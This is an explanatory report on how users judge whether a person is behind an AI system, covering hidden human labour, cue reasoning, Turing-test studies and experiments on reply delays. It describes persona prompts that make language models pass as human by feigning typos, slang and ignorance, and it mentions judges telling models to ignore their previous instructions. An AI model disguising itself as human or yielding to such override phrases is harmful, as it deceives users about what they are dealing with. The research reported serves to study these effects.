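# How users infer whether a human is behind an AI system, and why it matters

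## The ways a person can be behind an AI system, and what a cue can show

Many products that companies sell as artificial intelligence involve people in their operation. Workers may write the replies, check them before they go out, take over when the software gets stuck, or read the conversations afterwards. Users usually see none of this, so they have to judge whether a person is involved from cues such as how quickly a chatbot answers or how steadily a driverless car behaves. They use these judgements to decide what to confide to a system and whether to expect help from it.

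Suppose a customer asks about a refund in a company's chat window, and a fluent 150-word reply appears two seconds later. The customer will probably conclude, reasonably, that a machine wrote it, and may also conclude that no person is involved. The speed is much weaker evidence for the second conclusion, because a person can be involved in several ways without affecting how quickly the reply appears.

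### Five arrangements

In the simplest case, no person is involved in the exchange. People built the software and keep it running, but nobody can see or alter the conversation. The user sees the reply and how long it took. Neither shows directly that no person is involved, so the user can conclude this only by ruling out every way a person could be.

An after-the-fact reviewer reads or labels exchanges once they are over, for example to measure quality or prepare training data. The reviewer may see the whole conversation but cannot change the replies the user received. At most, the labels affect how later versions of the system behave. The user cannot detect this kind of review from the chat, because a reply that someone will read later has the same wording and timing as one that nobody will ever read. The user might be able to find out from a privacy policy whether people review conversations.

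Amazon's Just Walk Out technology uses cameras and sensors to follow shoppers around a store, and charges their accounts after they leave. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* recounts a report by the Information, a business website, that a team in India, which at one stage had over 1,000 people, trained the system and checked some sales by hand. An anonymous source said that up to 700 of every 1,000 transactions needed review. Amazon disputed this. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) gives the company's response that the workers did standard labelling and annotation and did not watch shoppers remotely. In both accounts, people looked at records of shopping trips, but neither account makes clear whether a worker's review could change the bill. If it could, the worker was doing something closer to approving the system's output than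 to reviewing it afterwards, and a shopper who had already left the store had no way to tell.

A standby helper steps in only when the system requests help or somebody sees it fail. Until then, the helper may be watching many sessions or none. After stepping in, the helper can change whatever the system does next. Scientific American gives the example of social media moderation, where an algorithm does the sorting and people in an office make the hardest decisions. The user might notice a pause at a hard moment or a sudden change in tone or competence, but ordinary exchanges contain no sign of the helper, who takes no part in them. Moradi and colleagues draw on a study of AI in janitorial and waste work by Fox and colleagues, which distinguishes the labour of stepping in for a failed machine from the labour of watching it for breakdowns ("babysitting the robots"). Only a helper who watches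 can catch a failure that the machine hasn't detected.

A person can also approve or correct the AI's drafts. This person sees the user's message and the proposed reply before the reply is sent, and can reword it or hold it back. The user sees only the finished text and the delay before it arrives. The length of the delay depends on whether the person reads every draft or only those the software flags. X.ai, which sold an automated assistant for scheduling meetings, seems to have come close to this arrangement. According to Scientific American, Bloomberg reported in 2016 that human trainers were reviewing almost all of the company's inbound e-mails. E-mail suits this kind of review because users don't expect an immediate reply.

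A live operator produces or enters the system's output while the user waits. The operator sees what the user sends and can change any of the output. A delivery robot may have a live operator piloting it from a distance, and remote workers entered or corrected orders for Presto's drive-thru voice system. Researchers use the same arrangement in Wizard-of-Oz studies, where a hidden person controls what participants think is an autonomous machine. Users have the most evidence of a person in this arrangement, because people type slowly and make characteristic mistakes. But an operator who picks a stored paragraph from a menu can reply instantly and without errors.

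A single product can combine several of these. Software might answer most questions alone, pass the difficult ones to a standby helper and send a sample of everything to reviewers. Companies and regulators use the phrase "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which a person takes part in, checks or can stop a system's decisions, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone which of these jobs the person has.

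### Three questions in one

A user who asks "Is anybody there?" could be asking at least three things: whether a person wrote the reply, whether a person can step in, and whether a person will read it later. The answers depend on how people are involved in the system.

| Arrangement | Did a person write this reply? | Can a person step in? | Will a person read it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person | No | No | No |
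| After-the-fact reviewer | No | No | Yes, if it falls in the sample |
| Standby helper | Only after taking over | Yes, once something or someone raises the alarm | Depends on the product |
| Person who approves drafts | In part, where the person corrected it | Yes, before the reply goes out | Has often read it already |
| Live operator | Yes, or chose it | Yes, throughout | Has read it already |

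Someone who tells a chatbot a secret because "it's only a machine" may be right that no person is typing the replies but wrong to assume that nobody will read the secret later. A passenger in a driverless car cares mostly about whether a person could step in. The refund reply is strong evidence about whether a person typed it, weak evidence about whether a person could step in, and no evidence about whether somebody will read it next week.

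In the opposite case, a person has written the words but is not present when the audience hears or reads them. In early 2024 a comedy special appeared that supposedly used a machine-learning program to imitate the late George Carlin. Under threat of a lawsuit from Carlin's estate, one of its creators admitted through a spokesperson that a human had written the jokes. A stored customer-service reply is a smaller-scale example.

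### Names for the hidden work

Writers on the subject use several terms that overlap but differ in meaning. Pseudo-AI is a product presented as automated in which people do a substantial part of the work. The journalist Olivia Solon used the term in a July 2018 Guardian headline, which the online exposition *Fauxtomation* reproduces. "Fauxtomation" comes from an essay Astra Taylor published in Logic magazine the same year, according to Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*. Taylor's term refers to hiding the human work, which makes machines look smarter than they are. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that this also inflates the value of the supposedly automated product.

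Heteromation is a broader idea and does not require deception. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use the term for systems that depend on human labour to produce value, though that labour is treated as worth little. Moradi and colleagues include self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's scanning in full view. They call this "pseudo-automation", which, unlike pseudo-AI, means using a machine to shift work onto unpaid customers. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's term "ghost work" refers to the low-paid work of labelling training data, handling unusual cases and fixing errors behind a platform that seems to run smoothly.

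Raicu says that some companies treat the people behind their AI systems as an interim step while the automation improves. Vertesi and colleagues (also discussed by Moradi and colleagues) describe "pre-automation", in which firms hire outsourced workers while investing in the technology meant to replace them, and later use data from the work to train it. If this is common, an assistant is more likely to have people behind it at launch than three years later, even if its replies look the same.

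### How much a cue shows

A cue is an observable feature, such as reply speed or a typing error, from which a user infers whether a person is involved. Two quantities fix how far a cue should move the user. The base rate is the share of comparable products that have a person in the role in question, which is where a sensible user starts before looking at any reply. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the cue is if a person is involved than if none is. A ratio of 1 means that the cue turns up equally often either way and should change nobody's mind. Below 1 it counts against a person, above 1 in favour. The rule for combining the two is short:

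odds of a person after the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

Some cues almost prove that a particular arrangement is not in use. The refund reply contained 150 words and arrived in two seconds. A person typing 40 words a minute would need 225 seconds to write it, and finishing in two would take 4,500 words a minute, so the reply's speed rules out live typing.

The same cue is much weaker evidence against an approver. Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that out of 1,000 chat products, 100 have a person approving drafts and 900 are fully automated, and that instant, fluent replies occur in 60% of the products with an approver and 95% of the automated ones. (An approver could not read 150 words in two seconds, so the 60% represents products where the approver sees only flagged drafts or cleared the standard wording in advance.) An instant reply could then have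 come from 60 products with an approver or 855 without one, so it lowers the chance of an approver from 10% to 60 out of 915, or about 6.6%. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63, which is not far from 1, the value for no evidence.

Suppose instead that the person in those 100 products types every reply live, so that the cue appears in only 1% of them, through a pasting accident. Among products that show the cue, one now has a person and 855 do not, so the probability of a person falls to about 0.1%. The customer sees the same reply in both versions, and the probability differs only because the customer is trying to rule out a different kind of person.

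In this example, a delayed reply is more informative than an instant one. A delayed reply could have come from 40 products with an approver or 45 without, so the chance of an approver rises from 10% to 47%. The chance also depends heavily on the base rate. If half of all products had an approver, as might be true among brand-new start-ups, there would still be a 39% chance of an approver after an instant reply.

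Ten instant replies in a row may be weaker evidence that no one is approving them than a customer thinks. If the replies were independent, each with a 60% chance of arriving instantly with an approver and a 95% chance without one, ten of them would lower the probability of an approver to about 0.1%. But if an approver has set the product to let routine answers through, routine questions will always get instant answers, and the customer will learn no more from the tenth than from the first. A strange or difficult question would be a better test, because the software might hold the answer back for the approver.

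### Why people rely on cues anyway

People in a chat window use rules of thumb rather than this arithmetic. *The MAIN Model* (2008), by S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media at Penn State University, describes how they do so. It assumes that people are "cognitive misers" who spend no more mental effort than a conclusion requires. Some feature of a website or device provides a cue, which triggers a heuristic (a simple judgement rule) that people use to decide whether to believe the content. One such rule is the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine's choices are objective and free of ideological bias. In one experiment, participants rated identical online news stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had. A human-like voice or personality tends to trigger a competing rule, which Sundar calls the social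 presence heuristic, and the user then treats the system as a social being.

Later work widened the idea. *Machine heuristic* (2024) reports three surveys of 1,129 people and derives a seven-item scale for how strongly a person believes that machines perform better. People label machines "efficient" and "rigid", among other things, which is close to calling them fast and consistent. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, also describe a negative version, contrasting users who think machines are more accurate than people with users who think machines are incapable of nuanced judgement.

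It is less clear how much the machine heuristic affects behaviour. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people booked a flight through a human or a machine chat agent, and they were more willing to give the machine their credit card details. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the experiment recorded their stated intention, and the kind of agent made no difference to people who did not hold the belief. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people factual claims from a human journalist or an AI news bot and found no significant effect of the label in the full sample. In an analysis they ran afterwards, the researchers found a difference only among strong believers in the machine heuristic. The effect may be fading as AI sources become ordinary. Sundar told Penn State that identifying a system as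 machine-based, with no human in the loop, could increase trust, so sellers still have a motive to do this.

In most of these studies, the user starts with a source that looks like or claims to be a machine, and the researchers measure what the user then believes about it. The refund customer reasons in the other direction, inferring from a fast, polished reply that it came from a machine, and then that no person was involved. This inference is easy to make because it uses the same association in reverse. But from knowing that machines are efficient, the customer can judge only how common fast replies are when no person is involved. The likelihood ratio also depends on how common fast replies are when a person is behind the machine, which the heuristic doesn't provide.

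A second line of research explains why the person behind the machine might not come to mind. Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers. One explanation was that users were being polite to the programmer, or to some imagined person in another room. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. All participants had an identical interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others with its programmers. If people think of the programmer by default, the two groups should have responded alike. They responded differently, as did the groups in a second experiment that replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person at the other end of a network. Sundar and Nass concluded that users respond to the computer itself as the source.

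Solomon and Wash (2014) argue in *Human-What Interaction?* that software, servers, engineers, companies and other users all stand behind a single interaction, and that a user can attend to only some of them at a time. A user can therefore easily overlook a worker who approves drafts, without having grounds to think that no such worker is involved.

The older findings may not hold for today's users. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original politeness experiment, in which people rated a computer tutor either on the same machine or on an identical one next door. In 1994, with ten people in each group, the same-machine ratings were higher, 5.6 against 4.5. In the repeat, with 132 people, both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar thinks people may respond socially to technology only while it is new to them, though participants may also have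 assumed that the two computers shared data and so been polite to both. Sundar and Nass were explaining a habit that has since disappeared, at least for desktop computers. It is unclear whether their result on who users have in mind carries over to a chatbot that says "I" and asks how the user's day went.

### Why cues wear out

People base their rules of thumb about machines on the machines they have encountered. The worry that a person is hidden behind a machine goes back to the early 1770s, when Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited the Mechanical Turk, a robed figure that played chess over a cabinet of clockwork. The clockwork was for show, and a human player inside the cabinet controlled the moves by candlelight. Amazon later named its marketplace for small online tasks after the machine.

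Edgar Allan Poe watched the Turk in Virginia in 1835 and argued the following year, in the Southern Literary Messenger, that a hidden person controlled it. Two of his arguments are about latency and error. He said that the Turk moved at irregular intervals, although regularity would have been easy to build in, and that it sometimes lost, whereas a pure machine "would always win". He also described an experiment based on the figure's shoulder, which moved slightly about two seconds before its arm did. If an opponent saw the shoulder move and quickly took back the move they had just made, the arm stayed still, even though the exhibitor had his back turned. Poe concluded that someone who could see the board must be in control.

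Poe was right about the hidden player, but none of his three arguments would work today. A chess program can take longer over harder positions, and a camera can register that a piece has been moved back. The argument from losing was bad even in 1836. Library of America (2018) counts it among the assumptions that show Poe's overconfidence in machines built on logic. He had in effect assumed that a machine would never lose, which made every lost game look like proof of a person. Chess programs went on to lose to people for decades.

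Modern cues can wear out faster because designers can change them. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats human-likeness as a set of design choices, and its examples of what developers simulate include human-like typos and human sounds. The usual motives are engagement, comfort and trust. In the invented example above, a slow reply was good evidence of an approver because only 5% of automated products were slow. If enough of them added a pause that only 60% answered instantly, the same share as among products with an approver, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the customer could infer nothing from reply speed. The polish of a reply also becomes a less useful cue as human operators start using spelling correction and machine-written drafts.

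Not all of these cues will become less reliable, however. An instant reply will still rule out live typing, because nobody can type 4,500 words a minute. But designers can slow a machine down, so a slow reply will become steadily weaker evidence that a person is present, as will one with a misspelling.

Human-like mistakes are harder to fake than pauses. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that to pass for a person, a machine must make the mistakes that ordinary people make, and that language models are unlikely to do so in practice because their makers want correct output. The developers in Olteanu and colleagues' examples, however, evidently do want mistakes. Kabbach accepts that a model could be trained to make them. Choosing the errors is difficult, since people misspell some words far more than others and random errors would not look like theirs.

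## Conversation tests: how judges tell people from machines

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, now known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Both witnesses try to pass as human. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could answer. The test also shows how people use cues, because researchers usually ask judges to explain their verdicts and can check which explanations accompanied correct verdicts.

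Many studies use a simpler two-party form, in which the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person. A judge can then catch every machine by calling every witness a machine, at the expense of misjudging every person. This isn't possible in the three-party form, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person instead of with a general idea of how people write. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) argues that this makes the three-party form harder for a machine to pass. In earlier three-party tests, judges picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

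### How well judges do now

Judges in the latest three-party test were right about as often as they were wrong. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports the test, which was run in Finnish in May 2026 and completed by 36 people. Each judge typed their own questions and saw two answers side by side, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges picked the person, 16 picked the model and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

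The researchers had expected judges to spot the model, because language models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. But the test had only 36 judges. Being right 17 times out of 33 is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 68%, so the judges may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect.

Judges can struggle to tell a person from a machine even when they know the person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's messages, on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance,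 though 13 out of 20 could easily reflect a real but modest ability to identify the author. The paper also cites an earlier study, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations fooled strangers much more often than acquaintances.

Sound seems to help judges tell people from machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue systems, human judges were right 73% of the time. They did better on dialogues between a person and a machine (84%) than on those between two people (70%).

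### From two-minute chats to three-party tests

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest test so far, an online game run by the company AI21 Labs. Over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with another player or a chatbot, then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters. They guessed right in 68% of games overall, 73% when their partner was a person and 60% when it was a bot. The bots ran on GPT-4 and other models of the time, so these percentages are out of date, but the chat logs are still a useful record of how people try to tell humans from bots.

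Many players looked for typos and slang. The designers anticipated this and told some bots to make spelling mistakes. In 26,000 conversations where someone commented on spelling, players recognised a bot only 54.7% of the time, which is worse than average. Questions about opinions and personal relationships made almost no difference. Players did better when they asked about wars and other geopolitical conflicts (recognising 68% of bots) or asked for something that chatbots usually refuse to do (64.9%). Other players switched languages, because a bot that claimed to know only English would often answer anyway.

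Players who talked about social media trends recognised people 79.7% of the time but bots only 55.4% of the time. They said "human" more often whoever they were talking to, and were no better at telling people from bots.

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a five-minute, two-party test later the same year. In Human or Not, both players guessed at once, so they spent some of their two minutes defending their own humanity. Jones and Bergen instead had one player ask questions and the other try to convince the questioner that they were talking to a human. They recruited 1,979 people, mostly through social media, and analysed 4,730 games. They built 45 versions of the machine player, varying the model, its settings and the prompt (the written instructions for how the model should behave). The most successful prompt described a sassy young person who types in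 lower case, spells badly, knows little and isn't trying very hard to seem human.

GPT-4 convinced judges that it was human in 49.7% of 855 games with the best prompt, but in only 6% of games with the worst. Real people convinced the judges in 66% of games. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did so in 22%, partly because some judges thought it was too bad to be a modern AI.

The players in that study had chosen to visit the website, and some of the human witnesses pretended to be bots for fun. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, therefore ran a controlled version. They paid 500 people to take part, assigned them to groups at random and had each play a single five-minute game. Using almost the same prompt, GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time and GPT-3.5 50%. ELIZA again passed 22% of the time, and real people were judged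 human 67% of the time.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested how well judges do when they can't ask questions. Each of 109 students read 50 transcripts from a set of 500 taken from the 2023 games. The students judged 48.6% of the conversations correctly, while the original interrogators had judged 64.8% correctly. The students judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time and real people to be human 58.2% of the time. Some of the gap between students and interrogators may have nothing to do with asking questions, because the students came from a different population and couldn't see how long each reply had taken.

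The transcripts did contain evidence that the students missed. A statistical method that compares the predictability of a message with that of slightly altered versions classified 69% of the transcripts correctly. GPT-4, acting as a judge, was right only 36.4% of the time. Newer models are much better at this. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), models had to pick the human witness's dialogue from a pair, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78% of the time.

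Jones and Bergen then used the three-party form in a study they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The researchers gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B a prompt describing an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games and LLaMa in 56%. When the researchers told the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, these figures fell to 36% and 38%.

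Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people, 15-minute conversations and the newer GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. Models also passed in the longer conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Bergen told the university that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish test weakens this explanation, at least for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT to write its own prompt, and it gave much the same advice as the American researchers had: write short, casual messages, forget details and avoid lists. Segersven and Henttonen added only an instruction to match the length of the human answer.

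### The reasons judges give

Judges most often cite how a witness writes. In the 2023 study, Jones and Bergen sorted 709 written explanations into categories, and 35% concerned linguistic style, such as spelling, grammar and tone. Another 27% concerned social and emotional traits, such as humour or a lack of personality. In the 2024 study the shares were 43% and 24%, and only 10% of reasons concerned knowledge or reasoning. The three-party study used somewhat different categories, but style was again the most common at 27%, followed by how the conversation went (23%), for instance whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Many judges had a feeling they could not explain.

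Judges disagreed a lot within these categories. In 2023, they called witnesses machines for being too formal or too informal, and for writing too much or too little. Some thought the grammar was too good, and others thought the mistakes were unconvincing. When two of the 2024 coders labelled the same games, each assigned only about half of the other's reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

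Speed also appears among the reasons, but the researchers had already done their best to make it useless. In the 2024 study, they delayed each machine reply according to a formula:

delay in seconds ≈ 1 + 0.3 × characters in the reply + 0.03 × characters in the previous message + a random pause

A 40-character answer to a 50-character question would take 14.5 seconds plus the pause. The rate of 0.3 seconds per character is about 40 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed. After two to five seconds, an animation showed the witness as "typing", whether or not anyone was typing.

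Judges still treat slow replies as a clue. In 2023, they cited slowness as a reason for a "human" verdict about equally often for people and for machines, so it was almost useless as evidence (the likelihood ratio was close to 1). Two judges in the 2024 study drew opposite conclusions from it. One was completely certain that GPT-4 was a person because it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa, and the other was completely certain that a real person was a machine, partly because the replies took so long.

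None of this shows how informative speed is when nobody disguises it. The Finnish test removed speed as a cue by showing both answers at once. Researchers have to vary the delay deliberately to find out how speed affects people's judgements.

### Which reasons go with right answers

Segersven and Henttonen asked judges for a verdict and an explanation after every question, which gave them 178 judgements to classify. They scored each kind of reasoning by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and dividing by the number of all answers, including undecided ones. A score of 1 means judges were always right, and 0 means they did no better than chance.

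| What the judge relied on | Share of judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 33% | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 41% | 0.14 |
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 14% | 0.29 |
| Evidence of a body and physical surroundings | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

The worst mistakes involved colloquial Finnish. Judges mentioned it in 23 judgements, always as a sign of a person, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. Treating it as a sign of the machine would have worked very well, because the model followed its instructions to write casually, while the people it competed with often wrote more carefully. Segersven and Henttonen attribute the mistakes to an outdated belief about what language models can do. In earlier imitation games, where the impostor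 was a person from outside the community, language had been the most reliable way to identify the impostor.

The positive scores are less certain. The score for technical knowledge comes from only 24 judgements and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two researchers also disagreed at first about how to classify 39% of the judgements.

Jones and Bergen's results support the idea that knowing how models work helps judges, at least while the weakness they exploit lasts. In their three-party study, the most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for disrupting a language model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges also tended to be right more often when their reasons concerned how directly a witness dealt with questions or what the witness didn't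 know. Some correctly identified a witness as human because it did not know something that any AI would know. A machine has to conceal knowledge to pass this check, and good persona prompts include instructions to do so.

Questions about human experiences show how quickly a method can stop working. In the 2024 study, interrogators who asked about them were right 75% of the time. In the three-party study, which used newer models, such questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer these questions easily because their training data contain so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The two studies also differ in format, so their results are only loosely comparable. Embodied experience can still be hard to imitate in a specialised community. Segersven and Henttonen mention a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a model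 could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Studies disagree about whether experience makes people better judges. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models were more accurate, and players improved as they played more games. The 2024 study found no benefit from knowledge, and the three-party study found no consistent effect of knowledge, age or chatbot use. Rathi and colleagues' students improved slightly over their 50 transcripts, although nobody told them whether they were right. Many said they looked for formal writing as a sign of a machine at first, and later for too much slang.

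### People taken for machines

Most discussion of these tests concerns machines that pass as people, but users who want to know whether a human is there also have to worry about mistaking a person for a machine. Judges in both of Jones and Bergen's GPT-4 studies made this mistake in about a third of their conversations with human witnesses.

The table compares how often judges said "machine" about people and about machines. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a "machine" verdict as evidence that a person is present. A useful "machine" verdict would have a ratio close to 0.

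| Test | People called machines | Machines called machines | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, two-minute chats | 27% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023, best GPT-4 prompt | 34% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024, GPT-4 | 33% | 46% | 0.72 |
| Rathi and colleagues, transcripts, best GPT-4 prompt | 42% | 22% | 1.9 |
| *Human or Machine?*, speech | 30% | 84% | 0.36 |

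If a judge in the 2024 study was equally likely to meet a person or GPT-4, 33 of every 79 "machine" verdicts would be about people, so 42% of those verdicts would be wrong. The students who read transcripts did even worse. Their "machine" verdicts were evidence that the witness was human, at least when the alternative was the best version of GPT-4.

When the witness was a person, judges' confidence had no relation to their accuracy in 2023, and in 2024 more confident judges were more likely to be wrong.

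In 2024, judges usually complained that witnesses, including the human ones, seemed to be forcing a persona, were too informal or lacked personality. In Human or Not, partners recognised very polite players as human 69.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for rude or vulgar players. A customer-service worker who writes politely and in complete sentences would presumably be more likely to be mistaken for a machine.

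Some of the errors come from how the tests work. In 2023, pranksters who imitated bots lowered the rate at which judges recognized humans as human, and a few judges doubted that other people were online. But the controlled 2024 study, with paid participants, found nearly the same rate. Jones and Bergen think the error grows as machines improve, because a sensible reply is no longer the good evidence of a person that it was when chatbots were bad.

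### What the tests leave out

Judges in these tests know that they may be talking to a machine and are trying to find out. Jones and Bergen therefore expect machines to fool people more easily in ordinary life, where nobody is looking for deception. The judges' suspicion probably also leads them to mistake more people for machines. But users of a product labeled as AI could make the same mistake, because they start out believing that they are dealing with a machine and have little reason to reconsider.

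Unlike most commercial chatbots, the machines in the tests also try to hide what they are. Judges identify them more easily when the disguise is weaker. In the three-party study, judges chose GPT-4o without a persona over the real person in only 21% of games, about as often as they chose ELIZA. The ratios in the table would be lower for an ordinary support chatbot, and a user who says a machine wrote its replies will usually be right.

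None of these tests lets a judge answer that a person is helping the machine, for example by correcting replies that software drafted. Each witness is either a person or a machine, and the researchers take steps to keep the two separate. Jones and Bergen's GPT-4 studies, for example, stopped players from pasting text into the chat, which would have made it harder for a human witness to use a chatbot's replies.

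*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for more uncertainty than most. People and language models chatted in groups of four for three minutes, then everyone tried to identify the humans without being told how many there were. The experiment included 17 people and 19 models, and participants still sometimes mistook models for people. But as in other tests, participants had to judge who was human, and each participant was entirely a person or entirely a model.

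Human or Not came closer to a mixed case by accident, because some players saved messages that bots had sent them in earlier games and sent these to their next partner. Jannai and colleagues found that this was common among the players whom others most often mistook for bots. These players were much like support agents choosing from a menu of prepared replies. Their partners correctly recognized the text as machine-written but didn't realize that a person was sending it.

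A judge who correctly identified a machine could still have been wrong to think the conversation was private. People at the university read many of the 2023 games to classify the interrogators' questions and reasons. Rathi and colleagues then showed 500 transcripts to their students, with about ten students reading each one.

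## Experiments on speed, errors and hidden operators

Researchers test how a cue affects users by changing one feature of a system, such as the delay before each message, and keeping the rest the same. In a few experiments, they instead have a person secretly operate a supposed machine and count how many users notice.

In most experiments on delay, participants know they are using a chatbot and rate how human-like it seems or its "social presence" (how strongly they feel human contact). They aren't asked whether they think a person is there, and someone can give a high rating without believing that a person is typing.

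### Delays added on purpose

The idea of slowing a machine down to make it seem human is as old as the Turing test. In a sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper, someone asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, which is 100 too low. Pereira, Coheur and colleagues (2016), in *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication*, describe later programs that used the same trick. In the 1990s, Michael Mauldin's chatbot Julia paused as if it were typing and left some errors in its messages. Philip Maymin's program in the 1995 Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, typed so slowly that one judge could ask only one or two questions, which also gave it fewer chances to make a mistake.

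Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Is Not Always Better*, tested response delays in an online customer-service experiment. Some participants used a chatbot that replied almost at once, while others used one whose delay depended on the complexity of its reply and of the previous message. Participants perceived the slower chatbot as more human and more socially present, and they were more satisfied.

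Other researchers had found that delays made a chatbot less likeable or gave people a worse impression of its personality. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, suspected that the results conflicted because some participants were used to chatbots and others weren't. They asked 202 people from a university's student pool to get advice on mobile phone plans from a chatbot. The instructions made clear that it was a chatbot, and it used the same dialogue for everyone. It replied within 0.4 seconds to 67 participants and after an average of 2.3 seconds to the other 135.

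Overall, the delay made almost no difference to social presence, which averaged 3.71 out of 7 without it and 3.76 with it. But it raised the score from 3.12 to 3.80 among people who had never used a chatbot and lowered it from 4.25 to 3.74 among people who had. Each change is roughly half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. The two groups gave the slow chatbot almost the same score, but the instant one seemed much less human to people who had chatted only with other people.

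Typing indicators, such as the animated dots that appear while someone writes a message, may work in a similar way. *The Chatbot is typing* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) reported preliminary results in which graphical indicators increased social presence only for people new to chatbots. Far fewer people are new to chatbots now, so a short pause or a row of dots probably does much less to make a chatbot seem human than it once did.

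### What people think a delay means

People who use language models often take a wait as a sign that the machine is thinking. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and Yin (2026) made 240 participants (Neuroscience News, *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*) wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a model's reply to begin. The tasks involved creating something, such as a piece of text, or getting advice. People who waited 2 seconds rated the model's output as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. According to Washington Square News (2026), the answers were the same at every speed.

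Participants attributed the delays to the AI's deliberation, though long waits sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt the system's reliability. These explanations all concern the machine, so a user who attributes a delay to deliberation could wait 20 seconds while a human operator typed an answer and be more impressed with the software as a result.

Waiting has had the opposite effect on people's opinion of forecasting algorithms. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In one, 304 people imagined being university admissions officers predicting how well applicants would do, and in another, 302 imagined predicting sales. Each participant read descriptions of six predictions, which came either from a colleague or from an algorithm. The descriptions said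 that three had arrived quickly (such as "immediately") and three slowly (such as "after a long pause").

Participants thought a slow colleague was more accurate than a fast one, but a slow algorithm less accurate than a fast one. The effects were small. On a standardised scale where 0.2 conventionally counts as small, slowness raised the colleague's perceived accuracy by 0.25 in the admissions study and 0.15 in the sales study, and lowered the algorithm's by 0.11 and 0.14. Participants in these two studies read about the delays rather than experiencing them. In a further study, which used sports predictions and rewarded participants for their decisions, participants were again more willing to rely on an algorithm when it was quick.

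Efendić and colleagues found that slowness suggested effort in both people and algorithms. Participants thought prediction was hard for a person, so they took effort as a good sign, but they thought it was easy for an algorithm, so effort didn't improve their opinion of it. If this is right, a slow machine should gain trust on tasks that people consider hard for machines, which would explain why Tan and Yin's participants preferred to wait. It might also explain the result of Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, who had in mind decisions as serious as granting parole.

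In conversation, however, people often want a quick reply. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 participants explained which virtual agents they liked best and least. Fast replies were the main reason for 25 of the favourite choices, and slow replies explained 22 of the least favourite choices. Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, in *Explaining the Wait*, suggest that experiments on delay disagree because participants often lack the context to interpret it.

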